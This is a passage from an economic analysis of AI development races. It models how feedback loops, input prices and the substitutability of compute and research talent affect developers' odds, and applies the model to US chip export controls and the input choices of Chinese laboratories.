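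Chan and colleagues describe the evidence as mixed, because developers already extrapolate from very small experiments and further research could make this more reliable. TasteVal supports the optimistic side only indirectly, because it shows AI getting more out of small experiments on a single chip, but not whether the results would hold in a model thousands of times larger.

### What feedback does to a lead

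*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes the view that whoever first automates AI research could turn even a small lead into an insurmountable one. Chan and colleagues warn that a state could turn a modest military lead into a decisive one. Neither work derives these outcomes from a contest model. The argument below is an inference from a standard growth equation combined with the contest success function.

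Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, starts from an equation in which the rate of improvement depends on the current level of capability, A:

dA/dt = k × A^g

The exponent g measures the strength of the feedback. If g is above 1, the proportional growth rate rises with A, so the more advanced developer grows faster. The table compares two developers that have the same k and don't learn from each other, with one starting 10 percent ahead. It treats capability as composite effort and sets r at 2.

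| Feedback exponent g | Lead when the follower has improved 10-fold | Lead when the follower has improved 50-fold | Leader's chance of winning at 50-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3% | 1% | 51% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 55% |
| 1.5 | 37% | 122% | 83% |

Without feedback strong enough to accelerate progress, a small lead stays small or fades. With it, the same lead can decide the contest.

The lead in time does not grow, however, because the follower moves along the same path, the same number of months behind, whatever the value of g. Feedback only increases the capability gained each month. This greatly helps the leader in a contest decided by relative capability, such as a military one, but would leave the odds unchanged in a contest decided by arrival dates, like the one Gan models.

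Ord shows that capability cannot grow towards infinity in a finite time unless the time needed for each round of the loop shrinks towards zero. Chan and colleagues note that training runs can take three months or more. If each round needs a new three-month training run, a developer three months ahead is about one generation ahead, and its advantage depends on how much one generation adds.

Leads among released models have become shorter. Epoch AI found that GPT-4 topped its capabilities index for roughly a year after March 2023, while the next-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. This is only weak evidence that feedback has not entrenched a leader so far, because a company's own next model can also end a lead, and the feedback was probably too weak to sustain itself for most of that period.

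## Which input to race in when rivals face different prices

The contest formula gives a developer a rule for choosing which input to buy with its next dollar, whether it wants to extend a lead or catch up. The rule depends on the developer's own prices and stocks of inputs, not on its rival's strengths.

### The value of the next dollar

Let p be a developer's chance of winning, V the value of the prize, sk the output elasticity of input k, and mk the amount the developer already spends on that input. One percent more of input k raises composite effort by sk percent and the chance of winning by r × sk × p × (1 − p) percentage points. It costs 1 percent of mk. Dividing the gain by the cost gives

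return on the next dollar = V × p × (1 − p) × r × sk / mk

This is the condition behind the solution of Arbatskaya and Mialon, with r × sk in place of their fixed exponent αk.

Suppose the prize is worth $100 billion, r is 1 and the race is even. A laboratory spends $15 billion on compute, which has an output elasticity of 0.6, and $8 billion on staff, with an elasticity of 0.4. The next dollar spent on compute returns $1.00, and the next dollar spent on staff returns $1.25. The laboratory should therefore hire until the return on staff falls to $1.00, which in the Cobb-Douglas case happens when staff spending reaches about $10 billion.

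The terms V, p and r are the same for every input, so they determine how much a developer should spend in total but not how it should divide the money. A developer that is far behind should therefore choose the same mix of inputs as one in a close race if they face the same prices. A rival's chips and researchers affect a developer's spending only by changing p, because the contest compares total efforts, not individual inputs. Looking for the input in which a rival is weak makes sense in a Colonel Blotto game, where each input might decide its own battlefield, but not in this contest.

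If a developer cannot buy more of an input, the rule gives the input's shadow price, which is the most the developer would pay for one more unit. Suppose the laboratory in the example has 2,000 researchers and cannot hire any more at the going rate. Adding 1 percent, or 20 people, would be worth $100 million to it, or $5 million per person. It now pays $4 million per researcher, so it would gain from hiring one away from another employer for up to a quarter more. The shadow price can also be lower than what the developer pays. Chips that stand idle for lack of researchers have a shadow price of zero, even if the developer is under contract to keep paying for them.

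### Racing from strength and racing in the bottleneck

Racing where you are strongest and putting everything into the bottleneck are both common advice, but they contradict each other. Which is better depends on σ and on what "strongest" means.

If a CES developer with equal weights on compute and talent has four units of compute for every unit of talent, and a unit of each has the same price, the next dollar spent on talent returns 4^(1/σ) times as much as a dollar spent on compute. This ratio is 1.7 at σ = 2.5, 4 at σ = 1 and 256 at σ = 0.25. When weights and prices are equal, the scarcer input is always the better buy, so having a lot of one input is not in itself a reason to buy more of it.

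A low price can justify buying more of an input the developer already has plenty of. If a unit of talent costs twice as much as a unit of compute, the developer should buy still more compute at σ = 2.5, because the price difference outweighs the factor of 1.7. At σ = 1 it should hire, and at σ = 0.25 it should hire even if talent costs 200 times as much. "Race where you are strongest" is therefore good advice when inputs are substitutes and the developer's strength is a cheap input, while "race in the bottleneck" is good advice when inputs are complements. In the Cobb-Douglas case, the developer should spend in proportion to the exponents whatever the prices, so neither piece of advice helps it divide a budget.

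### When one developer pays three times as much for compute

Suppose Developer 1 pays 3 for a unit of compute and 1 for a unit of talent, while Developer 2 pays 1 for each. The inputs have equal weights, r is 1, and both developers can buy as much as they want. Developer 2 then splits its spending equally between the two inputs at every σ, so it serves as a baseline.

By the standard CES cost formulas, Developer 1 spends a share 3^(1−σ) / (3^(1−σ) + 1) of its budget on compute. Its unit cost relative to its rival's is ((3^(1−σ) + 1)/2)^(1/(1−σ)), which approaches the square root of 3 as σ nears 1. At σ = 0.25, 3^0.75 is about 2.28, so the compute share is 2.28/3.28, or 70 percent. The relative unit cost is 1.64^(4/3), or about 1.93, so Developer 1 wins with probability 1/2.93, or 34 percent.

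| σ | Compute share of Developer 1's budget | Developer 1's chance of winning | Its compute, relative to its rival's | Its researchers, relative to its rival's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 16% | 41% | 11% | 168% |
| 1 | 50% | 37% | 33% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 63% | 35% | 42% | 73% |
| 0.25 | 70% | 34% | 46% | 61% |
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 75% | 33% | 50% | 50% |

At σ = 2.5, Developer 1 largely gives up on compute and employs two thirds more researchers than its rival. In the Cobb-Douglas case, it keeps its budget shares unchanged and gets a third as much compute for its money. When the inputs are complements, it spends a larger share of its budget on compute, the expensive input, because researchers would be of little use without chips. It ends up with fewer chips and fewer researchers.

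The elasticity of substitution, σ, changes the mix of inputs far more than it changes the chance of winning. An initial 1 percent increase in the price of compute raises Developer 1's unit cost by half a percent at any σ, because compute starts out as half of its budget. The results differ across values of σ only as the developer adjusts its mix. If it paid ten times as much as its rival for compute, its chance of winning would be 39 percent at σ = 2.5, 24 percent at σ = 1 and 17 percent at σ = 0.25.

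The threefold price hurts Developer 1 more when the contest is more decisive. At r = 1.5 and σ = 2.5, it lowers Developer 1's chance of winning to 37 percent. At the same r, if σ is 1 or below, there is no pure-strategy equilibrium, because Developer 1 would do better to spend nothing.

### Specialising in spending, in quantities and in research

At σ = 0.25, Developer 1 spends a larger share of its budget on compute than its rival does (70 percent against 50 percent), but it has less compute per unit of talent (0.76 units against one). Whether it specialises in compute therefore depends on whether specialisation is measured by spending or by quantity.

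A developer buys relatively less of an input when its price is higher. Tripling the price of compute relative to talent divides the ratio of compute to talent by 3^σ, where σ is the elasticity of substitution, so the shift is small for complements and large for substitutes. The more expensive input's share of spending falls only when σ is above 1. A developer stops buying an input altogether only if it can do without it, as in Hausken's additive contests when returns to each effort are constant or increasing.

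A laboratory can also specialise by having its researchers look for methods that need fewer experiments, or for ways to make progress with more chips and less human attention. If they succeed, the production function changes, and the same chips and people produce more effort. This specialisation would not show up in the laboratory's accounts or chip count until the new methods worked.

### Scarcity as a spur to invention

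Induced innovation is the idea that a high price for an input steers research towards using less of it. John Hicks proposed it in *The Theory of Wages* in 1932. The historian H. J. Habakkuk used it in 1962 to explain why American manufacturers, who faced higher wages than British ones, mechanised faster. Robert Allen has similarly argued that during the Industrial Revolution the spinning jenny spread quickly in Britain but slowly in France and India because wages there were lower, so the machine saved less money.

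*When Does Labor Scarcity Encourage Innovation?* (Acemoglu, 2010) shows that this argument holds only under a certain condition. Scarce labour makes it more valuable to save labour, but it also leaves fewer workers to use a new technology and lowers the profits of the firms that would adopt it. Scarcity encourages innovation if new technology reduces the marginal product of labour (what one more worker would add), as a machine that takes over a worker's task may do. It discourages innovation if technology raises that marginal product, as most models of economic growth assume. Acemoglu's earlier *Directed Technical Change* describes a similar tension between a price effect, which favours innovations for scarce inputs, and a market size effect, which favours innovations for abundant ones. The strength of both effects depends on the elasticity of substitution between the inputs.

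Under the marginal rule for a contest, a method that makes compute 1 percent more productive is worth as much as 1 percent more compute. With the rival's effort held fixed, its value is 1 percent of V × p × (1 − p) × r × s, where s is the output elasticity of compute. This is an application of the theory to AI, not a result from either paper. When compute is scarce, s is higher if σ is below 1 and lower if σ is above 1. The table applies the formula to the developers in the previous example, with a prize of $100 billion.

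| σ | Value of 1% better compute efficiency to Developer 1, which pays the threefold price | Value to Developer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | $39 million | $121 million |
| 1 | $116 million | $116 million |
| 0.25 | $156 million | $112 million |

Induced innovation in Hicks's sense, where a developer tries to save on the input that is expensive for it, appears only when compute and talent are complements. If they are good substitutes, the developer with expensive chips has less reason than its rival to economize on chips and more reason to look for ways to use additional researchers.

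Acemoglu's condition is stricter for a producer that is paid for its output. With this production function, better compute efficiency lowers the marginal product of compute only if σ is below talent's output elasticity, which is 0.5 when the inputs start with equal weight. The conditions differ because scarcity reduces the producer's output, so a given percentage improvement adds less, whereas a contest rewards percentage gains in effort however small the effort is.

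Whitfill and Wu's two estimates of σ, 2.6 and roughly zero, fall on opposite sides of 1, so theory alone cannot predict how a laboratory short of chips will direct its research. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) presents the Chinese developer DeepSeek's compute-efficient models as an adjustment to American chip controls, which would fit a σ below 1. But a compute-saving model by itself is weak evidence of induced innovation, because Developer 2, which has cheap chips, would also gain more than $100 million from each 1% improvement in efficiency at every σ in the table.

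A developer also needs enough compute to find and test methods that save compute. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) considers how many of a set of past techniques developers could still have discovered under various compute limits, and concludes that such limits alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. That is encouraging for a developer with few chips, though developers found those techniques while compute was growing. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a laboratory without much compute could not validate methods designed for very large runs. They add that academic laboratories already do some work on getting more out of small runs.

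### When the rival adopts the savings too

A developer that finds savings may still not improve its position, because a rival with plenty of compute can use the same methods. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, separate two effects of cheaper training. The access effect is that more developers can afford a given level of performance. For example, training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that a developer with a given budget can reach a higher level of performance. The distinction comes from *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020), which applied it to methods that save data.

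Pilz and colleagues argue that if everyone has equal access to the improvements, large investors in compute continue to reach new capabilities first, and smaller developers reach them later.

In the contest model, the leader also stays ahead, but σ determines whether its lead shrinks or grows. Suppose two developers have equal and fixed research staffs, equal weights on the inputs and r = 1, but one has a quarter of the other's compute. The developer with less compute then discovers a method that makes compute four times as productive.

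| σ | Its chance of winning before the discovery | If it keeps the method to itself | If its rival adopts the method too |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 37% | 50% | 30% |
| 1 | 33% | 50% | 33% |
| 0.25 | 24% | 50% | 44% |

In the Cobb-Douglas case, sharing the method cancels its effect on the contest. If the inputs are substitutes, the developer that discovered the method ends up worse off than if nobody had, because its rival has more chips to apply it to. If the inputs are complements, the discoverer keeps most of the gain, because it was short of compute while its rival already had nearly as much as its researchers could use. The objection to induced innovation is therefore weakest when the inputs are complements, which is also when induced innovation is most likely.

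This calculation assumes that the method multiplies compute by the same factor for both developers. But most past efficiency gains grew with scale, and Gundlach and colleagues infer from this that algorithmic progress has helped developers with more compute more than smaller ones. A method whose gains grow with scale would help the rival by more than a factor of four, but a search for ways to manage with few chips would probably not produce one.

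Other conditions favour the smaller developer. Pilz and colleagues note that some applications have a performance ceiling. Programs that recognise handwritten digits have been more than 99 percent accurate since the early 2000s, so a leader gains almost nothing from further efficiency and others can catch up. Access to improvements is also unequal. Mertens and colleagues conclude from the large efficiency differences between developers that a meaningful part of the gains is proprietary, and that technology may spread more slowly than people often assume. If a developer can keep a compute-saving method secret for a year, the middle column of the table applies for that year.

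### Raising a rival's price or lowering one's own

A developer can improve its relative costs by making its own compute cheaper or its rival's more expensive. Under the Cobb-Douglas formula, only the ratio of the two developers' prices matters, so tripling a rival's price helps a developer just as much as cutting its own to a third.

The two are not equivalent for other values of σ. A 1 percent change in an input's price changes the odds in proportion to the share of its budget that the affected developer spends on that input, and that share changes with the price. The table shows how much the price change would add to one developer's expected net gain, before subtracting the cost of causing the change. It starts from two equal developers with r = 1, equal weights, a prize of $100 billion and an expected net gain of $25 billion each.

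| σ | Tripling the rival's compute price | Cutting one's own compute price to a third |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | $9 billion | $21 billion |
| 1 | $15 billion | $15 billion |
| 0.25 | $18 billion | $12 billion |

If compute and talent are substitutes, a rival facing a higher compute price can hire more researchers instead. Even if it could buy no compute, it would still win 39 percent of the time at σ = 2.5, provided it could find enough researchers at the old salary. A developer whose own compute becomes cheap can switch to using more of it, and gains much more than it would from raising the rival's price. If the inputs are complements, the rival can't replace compute with researchers, and a developer with newly cheap compute soon runs short of researchers. So if the two measures cost the same, a developer gains more by raising its rival's compute price when σ is below 1 and by lowering its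 own when σ is above 1.

At σ = 0.25, about $16 billion of the $18 billion gain comes from a better chance of winning. The remaining $2.5 billion comes from lower spending, since both developers spend less when the contest is uneven.

*Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) proposed this strategy as an alternative to predatory pricing, in which a firm sells below cost to drive competitors out. A firm that raises its competitors' costs does not have to lose money first, and it benefits even if they stay in business. The strategy can also cost the firm almost nothing, as when a compulsory product standard shuts out competitors. In the paper's model, one dominant firm faces many small competitors, and the strategy pays if it raises the price at which the dominant firm can sell its original output by more than it raises that firm's average cost.

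Under this condition, a firm can gain from a price rise that it also pays. Salop and Scheffman cite Oliver Williamson's analysis of the *Pennington* case, in which an industry-wide wage contract raised costs more for small, labour-intensive coal producers than for large, mechanised ones. The same can happen in the AI contest. Suppose Developer 1 already pays three times as much for compute as Developer 2, and the price then rises by 10 percent for both. At σ = 0.25, compute is 70 percent of Developer 1's budget and half of Developer 2's, so Developer 2's odds improve by about 2 percent. At σ = 2.5, compute is only 16 percent of Developer 1's budget, and Developer 2's odds get about 3 percent worse.

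In an ordinary market, competitors' profits can rise along with their costs, because the dominant firm may raise its prices and the competitors can then raise theirs (Salop and Scheffman, 1986, *Cost-Raising Strategies*). But the prize in a contest has a fixed value, so a developer whose costs rise relative to its rival's is always worse off.

The contest model also assumes that a developer can change a rival's price for free. In practice, someone has to give up sales, pay for lobbying or buy inputs it does not need. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), which argues against a regulatory race to the bottom, puts Nvidia's lost sales from American chip controls at $8 billion in one quarter. Nvidia bears that loss, while American AI developers get better odds of winning. A model that treats a country as one player has to subtract the loss from the gains in the table.

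Another omission is who receives the extra money when an input's price rises. Salop and Scheffman point out that part of the higher cost is a transfer to the input's owners. If those owners are chip makers in the rival's own country, the transfer may pay for factories that later bring the price down.

The rival can also look for ways around the higher price, and it effectively pays no more than the cheapest of them costs. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) notes that export controls do not stop users in a restricted country from renting chips in data centres abroad, although governments can close this loophole. A rival that faces three times the price for compute can also cancel the disadvantage completely by making its compute three times as productive, provided it keeps the method to itself. Its incentive to try is greatest when compute and talent are complements,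 which is also when the higher price harms it most.

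## What chip controls did to the input mix of American and Chinese laboratories

American export controls on AI chips come close to a real test of the price theory, because they make compute more expensive for Chinese developers and leave the prices of their other inputs largely unchanged. The test is messy because the rules changed almost every year and Chinese laboratories found ways around each version.

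### The controls from 2022 to 2026

In October 2022, the US Commerce Department restricted exports to China of Nvidia's A100 and H100, then the leading AI chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), these chips exchanged data with one another at 400 gigabytes per second instead of 600. Rules that took effect in November 2023 restricted chips based on their total processing performance, which covered these versions too, so Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20. In 2024, the department also restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that leading AI chips need, which made it harder for Chinese companies to build their own AI chips.

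By May 2025, Nvidia needed a licence to sell the H20 in China, and in August the Commerce Department approved sales on condition that the government received 15 percent of the proceeds. In December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the more powerful H200 in exchange for a payment to the government, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026). One of the licence conditions caps the processing power of the exports at half that of the chips shipped to American customers, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*.

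All these rules applied to shipments of chips. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that, since 2023, Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad have needed licences too. But a Chinese company could still rent chips in someone else's data centre. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November 2026, limits such rentals by requiring exporters to get a licence before sending advanced chips to any data centre that they know will supply significant computing power to Chinese-owned companies.

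Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, added up across linked data centres. An H100 rates just under 16,000 units, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s, a tiny number by frontier AI standards. Data centres that already supply more than this have 90 days to obtain a licence. Exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now also need a licence, unless the chips are for American companies.

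Congress may tighten chip controls further. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that leaders of both chambers have agreed to add three chip bills to the annual defence bill. One would bar sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months. These chips are a generation ahead of the H200.

### The two countries compared

Analysts usually count compute in H100-equivalents, dividing a chip's peak speed by that of an H100. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, to produce 1.5 million chips in 2026, or 880,000 H100-equivalents. Nvidia's 5.9 million chips amount to 23 million H100-equivalents.

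Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimated the capacity of Horinger, one of China's largest AI sites, from cooling equipment visible in satellite images. Their estimate is 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent interval of 36,000 to 141,000. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre, has about 14 times that capacity. Only two other Chinese sites are likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

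The table adds data-centre capacity and the countries' shares of world compute. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) takes the shares from Epoch AI, and *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) counts the capacity building by building. The last row uses the company accounts described earlier, with Z.ai's first-half spending doubled to give a full-year figure.

| | United States | China | Ratio |
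|---|---|---|---|
| Share of world AI compute, 2025 | about 70% | about 15% | 5 |
| Leading chip designer's output, 2026, in H100-equivalents | 23 million | 0.88 million | 26 |
| Colossus 2 and Horinger, in H100-equivalents | about 1.1 million | 81,000 | 14 |
| Data-centre capacity for all uses, 2026 | 56 GW | over 24 GW | 2.3 |
| Research compute spending of one laboratory, 2025 | $4.1 billion (Anthropic) | $0.37 billion (Z.ai) | 11 |

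Nvidia's lead over Huawei in new chips is much larger than the United States' lead over China in existing compute. This is partly because Nvidia supplies the whole world and Huawei is not the only Chinese chipmaker, and partly because China's stock includes many foreign chips acquired before the controls or through loopholes in them. If the loopholes close, China's share of world compute should fall.

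The choice of compute ratio affects the odds in the contest. In the CES example with r = 1, equal weights and equal research staffs, a side with a fifth of its rival's compute wins 35 percent of the time at σ = 2.5 and 20 percent at σ = 0.25. With a fourteenth, it wins 30 and 8 percent of the time. Total compute is the better measure if progress comes from many separate experiments, and the largest site matters more if progress depends on a few very large training runs.

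Yew and Wen (2026), in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*, describe China's rapid expansion of its electricity supply as a way to narrow the gap. Cheap electricity can't make up for expensive chips. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that the site's chips and other computing equipment draw 170 megawatts and that it cost $6.4 billion to build, or 2.1 kilowatts and $79,000 per H100-equivalent. At an assumed 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity for each H100-equivalent costs about $1,500 a year, while the capital cost, spread over five years, is almost $16,000 a year. Even free electricity would lower the cost of compute by less than a tenth. Plentiful power helps more with speed, because a developer that can connect a new site quickly does not have to leave chips idle. But chips and electricity are used in nearly fixed proportions, and chips are the scarce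 input in China.

Researchers are harder to compare. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* finds that China publishes more AI research than any other country and that its citation-weighted output has risen sharply relative to America's. This suggests Chinese laboratories can recruit from a large pool of researchers. But publication data do not show how many of them work at leading laboratories or have moved abroad, and companies leave much of their best work unpublished.

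American and Chinese laboratories probably differ least in data. Both can train on the public web, and each has its own customers to learn from. ByteDance's chatbot Doubao, for example, has 345 million monthly users, according to Everlyn and colleagues.

### How Chinese laboratories adjusted

Renting chips abroad was the simplest response to the controls. In the model, renting lowers the effective price of compute, at best to what any other customer pays, so it gives a laboratory no reason to change its mix of inputs. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* notes that cloud providers do not publish how much Chinese companies rent. The comparisons above may therefore understate the compute that Chinese laboratories could use before November 2026.

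Domestic chips cap the price Chinese laboratories pay for computation, at least for as many chips as Huawei and its competitors can make. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei's Ascend 950DT costs about $20,000 and Nvidia's B300 about $40,000. At those prices, and based on their specifications, the B300 delivers 3.4 times as much computation per dollar. A laboratory that had to rely on Huawei would therefore be roughly like the earlier developer that paid three times its rival's price. However, the two chips provide the same memory bandwidth per dollar. Bandwidth matters most when a model is generating answers, so the cost disadvantage should be smallest for that work and largest for training.

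The available evidence on DeepSeek fits this pattern. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* reported that using Huawei chips had delayed training of DeepSeek's next model, and that the company still served most of its output on Western hardware. In December 2026, DeepSeek said that Ascend 950 chips were handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, so domestic chips have made clear progress in serving users.

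Evidence on training is thinner. The delivery company Meituan claims to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips, and Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines whether this is technically plausible. The chipmaker Iluvatar CoreX reports that its newest chip beats Nvidia's H200 on selected measures (DIGITIMES's *China's Nvidia H200 challengers look beyond GPU power* (2026)).

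Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* calls the software for Chinese chips bug-prone and poorly documented. A laboratory that switches to these chips therefore also needs more skilled labour for each unit of compute, which makes their true cost higher than their purchase price.

AI chips need memory as well as the logic that does the calculations, and Huawei is short of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). It has partly substituted a slower kind, which Epoch AI believes goes into half of its 2026 output of 1.5 million chips. Huawei uses those chips to read users' prompts, where bandwidth matters less. Another 430,000 chips depend on foreign HBM that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled in, and only about 240,000 use Chinese-made HBM.

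If Huawei could get more high-bandwidth memory (HBM), computing power would soon become its next bottleneck. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage over Huawei in usable memory to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028, while its advantage in computation per gigabyte of memory grows from nearly threefold to ninefold. If Huawei had only Chinese-made HBM, its output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028.

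Designing more efficient models is the closest laboratories come to substituting talent for compute. DeepSeek trained its V3 and R1 models on H800s and designed them to use only a small part of their parameters for each token. While researchers look for such a design, the laboratory is using talent to save compute. Once they find it, each chip does more work, as if compute had become cheaper. DeepSeek also published its methods, a spillover that its American rivals could use.

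Chinese companies have also adjusted how they serve users. SemiAnalysis mentions large batches, in which a chip handles many requests at once. This saves chips but usually slows answers, so a company using it gives up some quality of service instead of hiring more researchers.

Open release, in which a developer publishes a model's weights for anyone to run, is mainly an outward spillover. Alibaba released more than 100 open-weight models from one family in 2024. Developers gain research labour and serving capacity without paying for either, because outsiders improve the models and many users run them on their own chips, but competitors receive the models as well. *U.S. Technological Containment* finds that, within every size class, the best versions adapted by outsiders repeatedly match or beat the original release, with the largest gains for small models. Some Chinese developers may also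 benefit from an inward spillover, by training on the outputs of American models.

### What company budgets imply about σ

Under the price theory, a higher compute price lowers compute's share of a laboratory's budget if σ is above 1 and raises it if σ is below 1. Researchers can test this prediction against company accounts.

In the 2025 accounts, compute made up 75 percent of MiniMax's combined spending on research compute and staff, and 72 percent of Z.ai's. At Anthropic the share was at least 59 percent. The table starts from Anthropic's 59 percent and shows the share that a Chinese company should spend on compute if all three companies have the same CES production function and the price of compute relative to staff is three times as high for the Chinese ones.

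| σ | Predicted compute share at a Chinese laboratory |
|---|---|
| 2.5 | 21% |
| 1 | 59% |
| 0.5 | 71% |
| 0.25 | 76% |
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 81% |

The Chinese companies' compute shares match the predictions for a σ between 0.25 and 0.5. That range is too narrow to trust, because Anthropic's 59 percent is a minimum and the remaining 41 percent covers more than staff. If only half of that remainder paid for research staff, Anthropic's compute share would be about 74 percent, about the same as the Chinese companies', and σ would be about 1.

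Strong substitution is much harder to reconcile with the accounts. At σ = 2.5, the Chinese shares would fit only if Anthropic spent about $300 million on staff. Lower Chinese salaries would count further against substitution, because they would make compute relatively more expensive still. Chip rationing would also count against it, because rationing holds down spending on chips.

The calculation depends on the assumed threefold price. If MiniMax and Z.ai rented most of their compute at ordinary world prices in 2025, they had little reason to change their mix, and their budgets are weak evidence about σ. The companies also differ in ways other than the prices they face. A laboratory that follows others' published methods may need fewer researchers, which would raise its compute share even if chips cost the same everywhere.

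The controls may have changed American budgets too. When factories cannot quickly make more chips, the chips that China cannot buy go to other customers, which lowers prices or shortens waiting times for American laboratories. If compute and researchers are complements, these laboratories should buy more chips and hire more people, and the compute share of their spending should fall slightly. The effect is probably small compared with the growth of their budgets, so it would not be visible in one year's accounts.

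### Whether controls slow or spur Chinese AI

In spring 2025, RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* predicted that Chinese models would probably match American ones that year, even though the United States had far more compute. As of late 2026, the best Chinese models are still some months behind the best American ones.

That lag is shorter than the compute gap alone would suggest. The largest training runs have grown four- to fivefold a year, so a developer with a fifth of the leader's compute would reach a given size of run 12 to 14 months later, and one with a fourteenth would take 20 to 23 months. The shorter lag could come from better methods, rented chips that the estimates miss, or knowledge from American laboratories. American compute is also divided among several leading developers, who use much of it to serve customers.

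On one reading, the controls work because compute is hard to replace. The best evidence is how little compute Chinese industry can supply. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more AI compute than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. An H200 does about as much arithmetic as an H100, so those chips would have more than three times the capacity of Huawei's entire 2026 output. DeepSeek's training delay also supports this reading, since a laboratory known for its engineering could not easily work around poor chips. eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* reported in January 2026 that Chinese AI leaders were lowering expectations because of the shortage, though they also have an interest in looser controls.

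In Mertens and colleagues' regression, a tenfold increase in training compute raises the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.79. If an American model scores 80 percent, an equally efficient model trained with a fifth of the compute would therefore score about 70 percent. This handicap is noticeable, but it would not prevent a developer from competing.

These comparisons don't separate the effect of the controls from the effect of differences in funding. Anthropic spent 11 times as much on research compute in 2025 as Z.ai would have spent at its first-half rate. That gap is larger than the 3.4-fold difference in computation per dollar between Nvidia's and Huawei's chips. Even if both companies had got the same computation per dollar, Z.ai would have had less than a tenth of Anthropic's research compute. The controls may have contributed to the funding gap by discouraging investors, but Z.ai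 is also a much smaller company, and larger Chinese companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba would make a fairer comparison.

The opposing view is that controls speed up Chinese efficiency research and domestic chipmaking. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* argues that the controls have clearly accelerated China's drive for self-reliance while making limited progress towards their goals. Huawei's estimated output rose from 800,000 chips in 2025 to 1.5 million in 2026. *U.S. Technological Containment* also finds that Chinese research put more emphasis on compute-saving techniques after the 2022 controls. Around major American policy events, weekly copying of open language-model code rose by 0.143 copies per project for projects associated with China and by 0.012 for American ones.

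These changes coincided with the controls, but other events may also help explain them. OpenAI released ChatGPT weeks after the October 2022 controls, and interest in language models surged worldwide. China had already adopted a national policy of chip self-reliance in 2014. Much of Huawei's growth still depends on foreign memory chips, so its output overstates what Chinese industry can do alone.

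The evidence that scarcity made DeepSeek unusually efficient is also weaker than commonly thought. Mertens and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek used compute 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers did, whereas Microsoft, which had no shortage of chips, used it about 60 times as efficiently. The comparison is somewhat unfair to DeepSeek because it excludes the reasoning model R1 and because efficiency may be easier to achieve with small models.

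The two readings are compatible in the contest model. If compute and researchers were complements and the controls were working, we would expect a burst of efficiency research in China, as the earlier example of induced innovation implies. The disagreement is about whether the savings and new factories will eventually outweigh the lost chips. On current projections they will not this decade, since Epoch AI expects Huawei to remain well behind Nvidia until at least 2030.

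The remote-access rule may provide the best evidence so far. From mid-February 2027, Chinese laboratories that rented large amounts of computing power abroad could lose their cheapest source, while those with their own chips would lose much less. If the renters' models fall behind those of other Chinese laboratories and stay behind, compute is hard to replace. If they recover within a year without finding new chips, researchers can make up for more of the shortage than the company accounts suggest. The comparison will be useful only if the US government grants few licences and the laboratories that rented most were not already growing at a different rate from the others.

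## Inputs that must be committed years ahead

How fast a laboratory can recover from a chip shortage depends on how long each input takes to obtain. A research manager can reassign people within days and can cancel a running experiment, but adding computing capacity takes much longer. According to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, developers of frontier models once needed to rent only small amounts of compute, then had to negotiate purchases of tens of thousands of chips, and now need new data centres and more chip factories, which take several years to build.

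Transformers and grid connections may take longer to get than a data centre takes to build. GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026) cites Epoch AI's range of just over a year to about 3.6 years from construction to operation for gigawatt-scale sites. In the United States, large transformers take about 128 weeks to arrive, and the biggest take three to five years, according to The Next Web's *US power firms scramble for transformers and turbines*. Electrical Contractor's *How long does it take to power a data center* puts the average wait for a 100-megawatt grid connection at seven years in Northern Virginia, the world's largest data-centre market.

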